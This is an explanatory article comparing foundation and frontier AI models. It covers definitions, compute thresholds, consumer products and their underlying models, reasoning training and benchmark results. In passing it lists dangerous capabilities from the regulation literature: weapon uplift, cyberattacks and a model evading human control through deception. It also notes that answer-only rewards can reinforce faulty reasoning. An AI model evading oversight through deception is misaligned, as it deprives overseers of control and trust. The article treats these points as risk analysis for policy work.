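# Frontier AI models and foundation models: definitions, capability differences and what the distinction means for risk

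## What are foundation models and frontier models?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model, trained on broad data, that its developers or others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. The common variant "foundational model" means the same thing. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples, but researchers have also built foundation models for images, speech, robotics and protein structures. A frontier model is usually a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time.

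A foundation model is defined by how people built it and what they can do with it. Most definitions of a frontier model compare it with other models, so a model that qualifies now may not qualify a year later. The definitions also differ in what they compare.

### How developers make a foundation model

Almost all foundation models are neural networks, programs built from layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights and some other learned numbers are the model's parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Training sets the values of these parameters automatically.

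Pre-training comes first and takes the most computation. For a language model, developers gather a very large amount of text, clean it and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then predicts tokens it cannot see. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned by filling gaps in sentences such as "I like ___ sprouts", while GPT-3 and similar models predict the next token from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. Researchers call this self-supervision because the correct answers come from the text itself. Bommasani and colleagues explain that earlier methods needed examples labelled by people, and the cost of labelling limited how much data a model could learn from.

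All this adjusting takes a great deal of arithmetic, which developers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. (FLOP/s, or operations per second, instead measures a chip's speed.) A pre-training run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review advised by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

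Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad capabilities but is rough to use. Developers refine it in post-training. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from one field, such as a large set of radiological images. They may also reward outputs that human raters prefer, or answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. This kind of training also produces reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from larger models, more data and more pre-training. This shift makes it harder to identify the most capable models by their size.

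Other people can adapt a model further. A software firm can fine-tune it on the firm's own documents, and a user can adapt it for one conversation by describing a task in a prompt. The ability to adapt to a prompt, called in-context learning, appeared in GPT-3 although nobody had trained the model for it or expected it. Developers turn a model into a product by combining it with other software, and the result is called an AI system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

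Developers also decide whether to release a model's parameters. If anyone can download and run them, the model is open-weight. Otherwise it is closed, and users reach it through the developer's app or programming interface. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source, which also covers things like code, training data and documentation, though people still argue about which of these a developer must release. Both foundation models and frontier models can be open-weight or closed.

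### Why researchers chose the word "foundation"

Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, pointed out that neural networks and self-supervised learning had existed for decades. But before 2019, training language models by self-supervision was just one specialty within language processing. By 2021, almost every leading system in that field was adapted from one of a handful of models, such as BERT, and similar methods were spreading to images, speech and molecules. An improvement or a bias in one of those few models could therefore carry over to everything built on it.

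The group defined a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The definition sets no minimum size, and the word "generally" allows for other training methods.

In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) explain why researchers chose the term "foundation model". "Large language model" left out everything other than language, "self-supervised model" named only a training technique, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything important happened after pre-training. They chose "foundation" because a foundation is laid first, is of little use until something is built on it, and endangers whatever stands on it if it is bad. The researchers did not mean the term as praise. They wrote that they could not say whether existing models were trustworthy, and Bommasani and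 Liang called the foundations of the time shaky in significant ways.

The researchers who coined "foundation model" deliberately avoided "foundational" because they thought it implied that the models supply the basic principles of AI, which they neither claimed nor believed. They conceded that many people found "foundational model" more natural to say, and that variant is still in use.

Some critics saw the new name as marketing. Tech Brew (2021) quoted one who called it a "rebrand" that cut large language models off from earlier criticism, which matters when people find things through search engines. Bommasani and Liang accepted that the risk was real, but replied that the name makes the older criticisms more serious, since a flaw in a foundation does more damage than a flaw in one product. That is a fair point about the word's meaning, but it does not help a reader who searches for the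 new term and never finds the old critiques.

The definition is imprecise because it is hard to say how broad "broad data" must be. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested that the data should cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. A web crawl would meet that standard, but a set of weather records would not. They also thought that a model which only generates music has a much narrower range of uses, and they were not satisfied that any of their proposed wordings would work in a regulation. Bengio and colleagues apply a looser standard, counting AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to related problems. In its glossary entry *What are Foundation Models?*, Stanford HAI, which houses the original group, now also stresses scale, typically billions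 of parameters. These differences hardly matter for the large language models at the centre of most debates, which qualify under every version.

### How "frontier" acquired its definitions

"Frontier" became a technical term within about six months. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, offered what it called a loose definition as part of an argument about safety testing. In July, Anderljung's group proposed regulating frontier models. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in a statement published by Anthropic (2023). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted the founders' definition in its news report. The forum has since replaced that definition with the one in its *Our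 mission*.

Governments quickly adopted the word "frontier". A British minister told Parliament that on 7 September 2023 the government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. That November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a description of frontier AI in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and described frontier AI in almost the same words (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

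| Date | Source | Key wording | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models", and different from other models | Rank, plus novelty |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks" | Danger |
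| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum at its launch, as quoted by the IAPP | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | Rank |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, UK government | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | Rank |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments, AGORA | "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | Rank |
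| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | "matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced AI" | Rank |
| Current in 2026 | Frontier Model Forum | outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" | Rank, with a year's allowance |

Small differences in wording change which models qualify. The forum's launch definition required a model to *exceed* the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that excludes every model already on the market, because even the best of them cannot exceed itself. "Match or exceed" fixes this, but it still leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced", and whether a model that leads in coding but trails in biology matches them. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with their own definition, because someone would have to choose which tests to include in "average capabilities" and how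 to weight them.

The Frontier Model Forum's present definition is deliberately looser. The forum uses it to decide which companies may join, and says it wants to include more than the makers of the very latest models. It is also the only definition in the table that specifies what evidence counts, which can be either conventional performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

Multi-step reasoning, which people often give as the dividing line between foundation and frontier models, does not appear in any of these definitions.

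### Rank, danger and training resources

Most of the definitions compare a model with the best models of its time. Anderljung and colleagues instead define frontier models as those that could have dangerous capabilities, such as enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, or evading human control through deception. They chose the word "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they proposed, such as risk assessment, have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. A definition limited to models that *do* have such capabilities would apply too late.

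In 2023 they thought that no deployed model had yet reached that level, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. That uncertainty is enough to meet the "could" wording, even though the companies had not shown that the models were dangerous.

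Nobody can reliably apply a danger test to a model that does not exist yet, so Anderljung and colleagues looked for substitutes. The simplest was the amount of computing used in training. They suggested a possible threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, which they estimated would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. Developers know roughly how much computing a planned model will use before training begins, and the number leaves little room for dispute. But algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, also objects that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on compute can stop serving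 its purpose. Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have still used compute thresholds, though the numbers and their effects differ.

Anderljung's group also considered a hybrid, in which a regulator would identify the most capable model that testers have shown to lack dangerous capabilities, and regulate only models likely to surpass it. The category would then shrink as evidence accumulated. Someone would still have to judge in advance whether a new model will be stronger than an old one, which is difficult when the new one uses less computation but a better algorithm or better data.

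The tests can classify the same model differently. Suppose a company releases Heron, an open-weight language model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It ties on the usual benchmarks with the world's best model, released four months earlier, and safety testers find nothing alarming. Heron is a frontier model under the Bletchley and Seoul wording, because it matches the leader, but not under the forum's launch definition, which requires a model to exceed the leader. It also falls well short of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Whether it meets the danger test depends on how "could" is interpreted. The testers found no dangerous capability, but Heron is at the state of the art, and Anderljung's group would have regulators treat such models as ones that could have one.

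A month later, a competitor releases a better model. On a strict reading of the Seoul wording, Heron is no longer a frontier model. It still is under the forum's current definition, because it only has to beat models that have been in wide use for a year, and the model it ties with is too new to count. Eight months after Heron's release, that model has been in wide use for a year. Heron only equals it, so Heron stops being a frontier model under the forum's definition too.

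Suppose, finally, that someone fine-tunes Heron on virology data, which barely increases its training compute, and the new version can give a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen. Heron does not rank among the leading models, but for the first time it clearly counts as a frontier model under a definition based on danger. Anderljung and colleagues include any foundation model that people could fine-tune to pose a severe risk, even in one narrow field.

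### How a model stops being a frontier model

Almost all frontier models are foundation models. Anderljung's group defines them as a subset of foundation models. GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, used the "match or exceed" wording and observed that as of October 2023 frontier AI "primarily encompasses foundation models". The categories overlap because most of the definitions require ability across a wide variety of tasks, which developers obtain by training on broad data.

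Definitions of frontier AI differ on whether to include narrow models. The Bletchley Declaration also includes "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models, though they considered a troubling case in which researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They thought targeted laws would deal with such tools better. The Seoul commitments cover "models or systems", so a product built from several models can itself count as frontier AI.

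The set of foundation models that count as frontier models changes constantly. BERT and GPT-3 are still foundation models, as they were in 2021, because newer models don't change what data they were trained on or whether people can adapt them. GPT-3 was also among the most capable language models of 2020, but it lost that rank when OpenAI and other developers built better ones. A claim that a model is "frontier" in this sense therefore needs a date.

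A model that meets one of the other tests still meets it after better models appear. A model trained with more compute than a fixed threshold stays above it, even when its abilities have become ordinary, while newer models of equal ability can fall below it if they were trained with less compute. A model that can help a novice make a weapon can still do so when it is no longer among the best, and the number of models that meet the danger test rises as more developers reach that level. If the weights are open, the developer cannot recall the copies.

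## Are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot frontier models?

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are products. Each gives some of its customers a model that is at the frontier or was there a few months ago, while people who pay nothing usually get a weaker one. A common explanation mistakenly calls the four products general foundation models and treats frontier models as a separate class capable of advanced multi-step reasoning. Multi-step reasoning is not in the formal definitions, and this distinction is mostly wrong because weaker models now reason in steps too.

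*What is a frontier model?*, an explainer from the network equipment maker Cisco, clearly illustrates the reasoning half of this split. Its comparison table attributes "basic pattern matching & summarization" to "standard foundation models" and "complex, multi-step logical reasoning" to frontier models. The explainer lists the GPT-4 series, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 as frontier models, puts none of the four products in the lower class, and describes frontier models as a category of foundation model.

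Those examples do not fit the table. Cisco describes frontier models as having trillions of parameters and using at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, but Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, eighteen months before its first reasoning model. The table also limits standard foundation models to the domains they were trained on, but foundation models are by definition adaptable to many tasks.

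Journalists tend to apply "frontier" to the leading companies' latest models. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, includes "the latest variants of Claude, GPT and Gemini". TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* lists GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its definition, a model trained on large datasets that can handle complex tasks, would fit almost any foundation model. The companies can use the term just as loosely. Anthropic advertised Claude Sonnet 5 in its *Newsroom* as delivering "frontier performance", even though Sonnet is its medium-sized line, as 9to5Mac explains, and ranks below Opus.

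### Models, systems and products

A product is what a company sells under a brand name. It can include several models, AI systems built from them, and price plans. ChatGPT and Copilot are product names. "Claude" and "Gemini" are each the name of both an app and the family of models that runs it, which is one reason people confuse models, systems and products.

Fenwick's *Did you know Claude is included in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a consultancy's guide for office users, compares the model to an engine and the harness to a steering wheel. A harness is the set of tools, workflows, data access and controls around a model that lets it do a job. The comparison understates the harness's role, because the harness also determines which files the model can read and which actions it can take.

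The same model can appear in different systems. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched together in June 2026, share an underlying model, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general public*. Anthropic lifted some safeguards in Mythos 5 and did not make that version available to the general public. A test of Fable 5's hacking skills therefore measures the model and its safeguards together.

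One product can also use many models. Whether a person is using a frontier model depends on which model answers the request, and that varies with the plan, the settings, the date and sometimes the subject of the question.

### Which models the products run on

The model that answers in ChatGPT depends on the user's plan and on a slider that sets how much effort goes into an answer. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the arrangement as of late November 2026. When a paying user selects GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol handles every effort level from Instant to Extra High, and the stronger GPT-6 Astra handles the top level, Pro. The Plus plan stops at High. Only the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans offer Astra in ordinary chat, and they limit its use. When a subscriber on the $200 plan runs out of the weekly allowance, ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. To use GPT-6.2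 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI has released, users have to leave ordinary chat and open Work or Codex, which OpenAI intends for longer projects and programming.

Free ChatGPT users get a model from the Luna line, the cheapest in the family, but OpenAI's pages differ on which one. The *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October announced GPT-6 Luna for free users, but the later help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

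OpenAI used to leave more of this choice to software. 9to5Mac describes automatic routing as the defining feature of GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025. ChatGPT judged each request and either answered quickly or used deeper reasoning. GPT-5.5 worked similarly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* says that a user who chose the Instant model could get the Thinking model on a hard question, and that ChatGPT did not always show the switch.

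In August 2026 OpenAI began using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both jobs, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). On the Plus and Pro plans, Instant no longer switches to a higher level for a complex request, even when the user types "think harder", though OpenAI says ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

Anthropic's strongest generally available model is Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that free users cannot select it. Subscribers to the Max and Ultra plans can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable models, while those on the cheaper Pro plan pay for each use. Sonnet 5 became the default for Free and Pro users when it came out in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*.

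Users who pay for Fable sometimes get answers from another model. In most Claude applications, questions that trigger the cybersecurity safeguards go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and questions that trigger the biology safeguards go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Which Gemini models a user can access depends on the price of their plan. According to Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, the free plan includes a Flash-Lite model, the $4.99 plan adds Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the $19.99 plan adds Argon, and plans from $99.99 a month add Carbon. Complex prompts and long chats use up a plan's allowance faster because Google counts the computing each request uses. The same page still calls the older 3.1 Pro Google's "leading model", so even a company's own sales page can be out of date about which of its models is best.

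Microsoft sells several products called Copilot. Here the name refers to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and other office software. It has always used OpenAI's models, and Microsoft added Anthropic's as an option in September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Quartz (2026) reported that by July 2026 Microsoft was offering GPT-5.6, which Copilot could select automatically or users could choose from a menu. According to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*, GPT-5.6 also became the preferred model in Copilot, after Claude had gained ground there.

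Two firms paying for Copilot may have different models. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, found that Microsoft switches Claude on by default for commercial customers but leaves it off in the EU and UK. Users may also not know which model they have. Around 7 July 2026, the menu in Copilot Chat stopped listing GPT versions by name and offered "Auto", "Quick Response" and "Think Deeper" instead, according to Collab365's *Copilot Chat model picker swaps GPT names*. The names came back for at least some users the next day.

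| Product | Maker | Main underlying models | What free users get | Is its strongest model at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in chat; GPT-6.2 Astra in Work and Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Claude | Anthropic | Fable 5.2, with the Opus and Sonnet lines below it | Sonnet 5, as of June 2026 | Yes |
| Gemini | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Hydrogen; Flash-Lite | Flash-Lite | Yes |
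| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft | GPT-5.6, with Claude as an option, as of July 2026 | Not applicable: companies buy it by subscription | Yes in July 2026; GPT-5.6 has since fallen behind |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all count as frontier models because their best models are close rivals. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on most tests but loses to Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business workflows.

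Copilot is harder to classify. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship in July, but the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September. If an office still uses GPT-5.6 through Copilot in December, its model no longer matches the leading ones and so falls outside the Bletchley and Seoul wording. The model almost certainly still meets the Frontier Model Forum's looser definition, which allows a year's leeway.

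### How a model learns to reason in steps

Suppose a shop raises the price of an £80 coat by 25 per cent, takes 20 per cent off the new price in a sale, and then adds 20 per cent tax. What does the customer pay?

A model that answers directly has to produce the figure straight away. One tempting shortcut is to add up the percentages, 25 − 20 + 20 = 25, and raise the original price by 25 per cent, which gives £100. A model that works in steps writes something like this:

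1. The price after the increase is 80 × 1.25 = £100.
2. The sale price is 100 × 0.80 = £80.
3. The price with tax is 80 × 1.20 = £96.

The correct answer is £96. Current models can solve a problem this small either way, but direct answers become less reliable as the number of steps grows. A typical language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If the answer has to come first, all the work must fit into that amount. Writing the steps gives the model more rounds of computation and leaves each intermediate result in the text for later steps to use. Mistakes also carry forward, so if the model writes £105 in the first step, everything after it will be wrong unless the model goes back and checks.

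Researchers first used prompts to get models to write out their steps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that a very large model, PaLM, would do this if the prompt included a few worked examples. The share of school mathematics problems it solved rose from 18 to 57 per cent without any retraining. But the technique helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, as smaller ones wrote fluent steps that led to wrong answers.

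The next advance was to train models to reason through reinforcement learning, by rewarding answers that a program can check. The rewards make a model more likely to repeat whatever earned them. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, which wrote a long chain of thought before each answer and showed users only a summary. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question, but published little about the method.

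DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published much more in January 2025, when it released R1 as an open-weight model along with a paper on how it had trained it. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program scores every attempt. The training algorithm then compares each score with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Say a model tries the coat problem four times and reaches £96 once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the text of the correct attempt more likely and that of the others less likely. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the useful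 problems are those it solves only some of the time.

DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without human-written examples of reasoning, rewarding only correct answers and a required format. During training, the model began to write longer chains of thought and revisit its earlier steps. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself on several thousand readable examples before applying reinforcement learning.

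In this training, a program that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and faulty arguments that happen to reach the right answer. Such a program is also harder to build for legal advice or a business plan than for algebra.

After training, the developer or user can still decide how much inference compute a model uses, which is the computation it performs to produce an answer. A model can use more by writing a longer chain of thought, or by making many attempts and choosing among them. OpenAI reported that, on the same mathematics competition, o1 scored 74 per cent with one attempt per problem and 83 per cent when it gave the most common of 64 answers. This extra computation does not count towards training compute, which is a difficulty for laws that rely on that figure.

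Reasoning can make an answer much more expensive. Anthropic charges developers $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so a direct answer of 500 tokens costs two cents. If the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first, that adds 80 cents. This helps explain why companies limit use of their higher settings by plan.

A reasoning model still only produces text. To repair a computer program or organise a trip, it needs a harness, which works with it in a loop:

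1. The model considers the goal and writes a request to use a tool, for example to run a set of software tests.
2. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text.
3. The model reads the result and decides what to do next.
4. The loop continues until the model finishes, or until the harness or a person stops it.

An AI system that pursues a goal over many steps in this way is an AI agent. One example is OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026. Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and keeps working on a goal between conversations with its user.

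### Is reasoning a good dividing line?

Reasoning used to be a fair sign that a model was near the frontier. In 2022, writing out reasoning steps helped only very large models, and in late 2024 few companies had trained a reasoning model. That changed quickly in 2025, largely because of distillation (training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs).

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on examples that R1 had helped to produce. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics competition, not far below R1's 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a base model of that size, without R1's examples, and that model reached only 47 per cent. R1's examples made it much easier for the small models to learn to reason.

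Other developers soon released small reasoning models of their own. The smallest model in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family, released in April 2025, has 0.6 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2. It would not count as a frontier model, yet it can work through intermediate steps before answering, in a thinking mode that users can turn on or off. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model that runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

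Free products offer reasoning too. In April 2026, Google gave people without a paid plan some access to Gemini's Thinking option. In August, free ChatGPT users got a Think button, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. The button uses Luna, the cheapest model in its family.

Many models now have a setting for how much they reason. GPT-6 Sol gives quick answers at Instant and long, considered ones at Extra High. OpenAI wrote in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that higher effort should feel like the same model taking more time, not like a switch to a different one. If multi-step reasoning made a model a frontier model, whether GPT-6 Sol was one would depend on the setting the user chose.

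A tiny model can write out steps but cannot do the kind of reasoning that Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra can, so one could defend the split by stressing the word "advanced". But "advanced" then means advanced compared with other models of the time, which is the comparison most of the formal definitions already make. Reasoning becomes one of several abilities on which to rank models, along with coding and scientific knowledge, and a model can be good at some of these and weak at others. For example, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 close to Opus 4.8 in overall performance but much less able at cybersecurity tasks than its Opus models of the time.

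The split is more useful as a description of how long a model can work without help, because small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent, and a single mistake ruins the job. Over ten steps they succeed about 90 and 99 per cent of the time, so a casual user might hardly notice the difference. Over a hundred steps the figures are about 37 and 90 per cent. Agents do better than this simple calculation suggests when they notice and correct their mistakes, but models also differ in this ability.

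The makers of frontier models now advertise this kind of endurance. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days, check its own results and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Subagents are additional copies of the model, or other models, that each take part of the job. For most everyday coding and office work, however, Anthropic recommends starting with the cheaper Opus 5.5. The difference between a frontier model and a good ordinary one is easiest to see on long, ambiguous jobs, which many users rarely assign.

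No fixed task length separates frontier models from other models. Anthropic said Sonnet 5 could plan, use tools and run on its own at a level that had required larger, more expensive models a few months earlier. The harness also affects the result. A weaker model that runs the tests after every change may finish a repair that a stronger model gets wrong without tests.

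## How far ahead are frontier models, and for how long?

How far frontier models lead depends on the test. On short puzzles with one right answer, the best models of late 2026 score about 95 per cent, while many cheaper or open-weight models score between 40 and 85 per cent. On unfamiliar games that can take hundreds of moves, the best models score 70 to 80 per cent, and several of the cheaper ones score below 6 per cent. Open-weight models have usually matched a frontier score within three to nine months, and the longer delays were on tests of difficult or lengthy work.

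### Puzzles and games

The ARC Prize Foundation tests small and open-weight models as well as leading ones on ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, so the models can be compared on the same tasks. In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by moving every blue shape until it touches a red one. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and a nearly correct grid gets no credit.

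ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to try actions, see what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before launch, and people can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it.

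The score depends on efficiency as well as success. At launch, the foundation divided the human baseline by the number of actions the model took and squared the result. If people need 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model gets (20 ÷ 40)² = 25 per cent for that level. If it needs 200, it gets 1 per cent. Squaring pushes the scores of inefficient players towards zero, so a model with a very low score may still have finished some levels, but slowly.

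Even the frontier models of March 2026 scored below 1 per cent. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* gives 0.37 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26 for GPT-5.4 and 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6. Their successors GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 that month, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a report on the foundation's December results, gives 81.2. All these scores come from the foundation's standard harness. The choice of harness affects scores a great deal, as the two results for Astra below show.

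The best source on weaker models is ARC Prize's own list, *Results*. An earlier review, ARC Prize (2025), adds Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model of December 2025.

| Model | Description | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's strongest released model | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% (standard harness) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's strongest generally available model | November 2026 | 93.8% | 79% (standard harness) |
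| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic's medium-sized line | September 2026 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Smaller model from the start-up Thinking Machines | November 2026 | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October update of DeepSeek's Flash line | October 2026 | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | July 2026 | 61.4% | No score listed |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's small line | October 2026 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
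| Qwen3.8-27B | Small model from Alibaba | August 2026 | 42.4% | No score listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Best commercial model a year earlier | December 2025 | 37.6% | Released before the test |

On ARC-AGI-2, the weaker models of 2026 trail the leaders but beat the previous year's frontier models. Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for simple, high-volume work, scores 24 points higher than Opus 4.5. Even the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model outscores Opus 4.5.

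The models' scores differ much more on the games than on the puzzles. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are two points apart on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Some of that difference may come from the harness, because the foundation's list mixes scores from different set-ups without labelling them. Comparing the low scores with Fable 5.2's 79 per cent on the standard harness is safer. That comparison is fair if Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also used the standard harness, and if they used a more helpful one, they would probably have scored even lower on the standard harness, making the real gap wider.

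### Mathematics, long tasks and combined scores

FrontierMath tests a narrower skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched it in November 2024 with several hundred unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for it. Some would take a specialist days. Each answer is a number or another exact mathematical object, so a program can check it and a model is very unlikely to guess it. The leading models of 2024 solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems, while the best models of autumn 2026 solve nearly all of them. FrontierMath can no longer rank the leading models, but it can still show when others catch up. When Epoch tested several Chinese open-weight models in January 2026, their best scores on the main set of problems were about seven months behind the frontier.

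METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that take them anything from a few seconds to many hours. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. The fitting procedure picks the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely.

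A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.7 should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, 80 per cent of those that take 15 minutes and 20 per cent of those that take four hours. The horizon refers to human working time, so the model may finish in minutes. Because the model fails at half of the hour-long tasks, people can't rely on it for an hour's work.

In November 2025, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about two hours and 40 minutes. The horizon of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was a little under an hour. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about the same level as Kimi in February 2025, which puts Kimi roughly nine months behind. METR ran Kimi through an outside hosting company, which may have lowered its score. By February 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with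 a plausible range of six to 98 hours. METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model, so it could tell that the horizon had grown a lot but not exactly how much.

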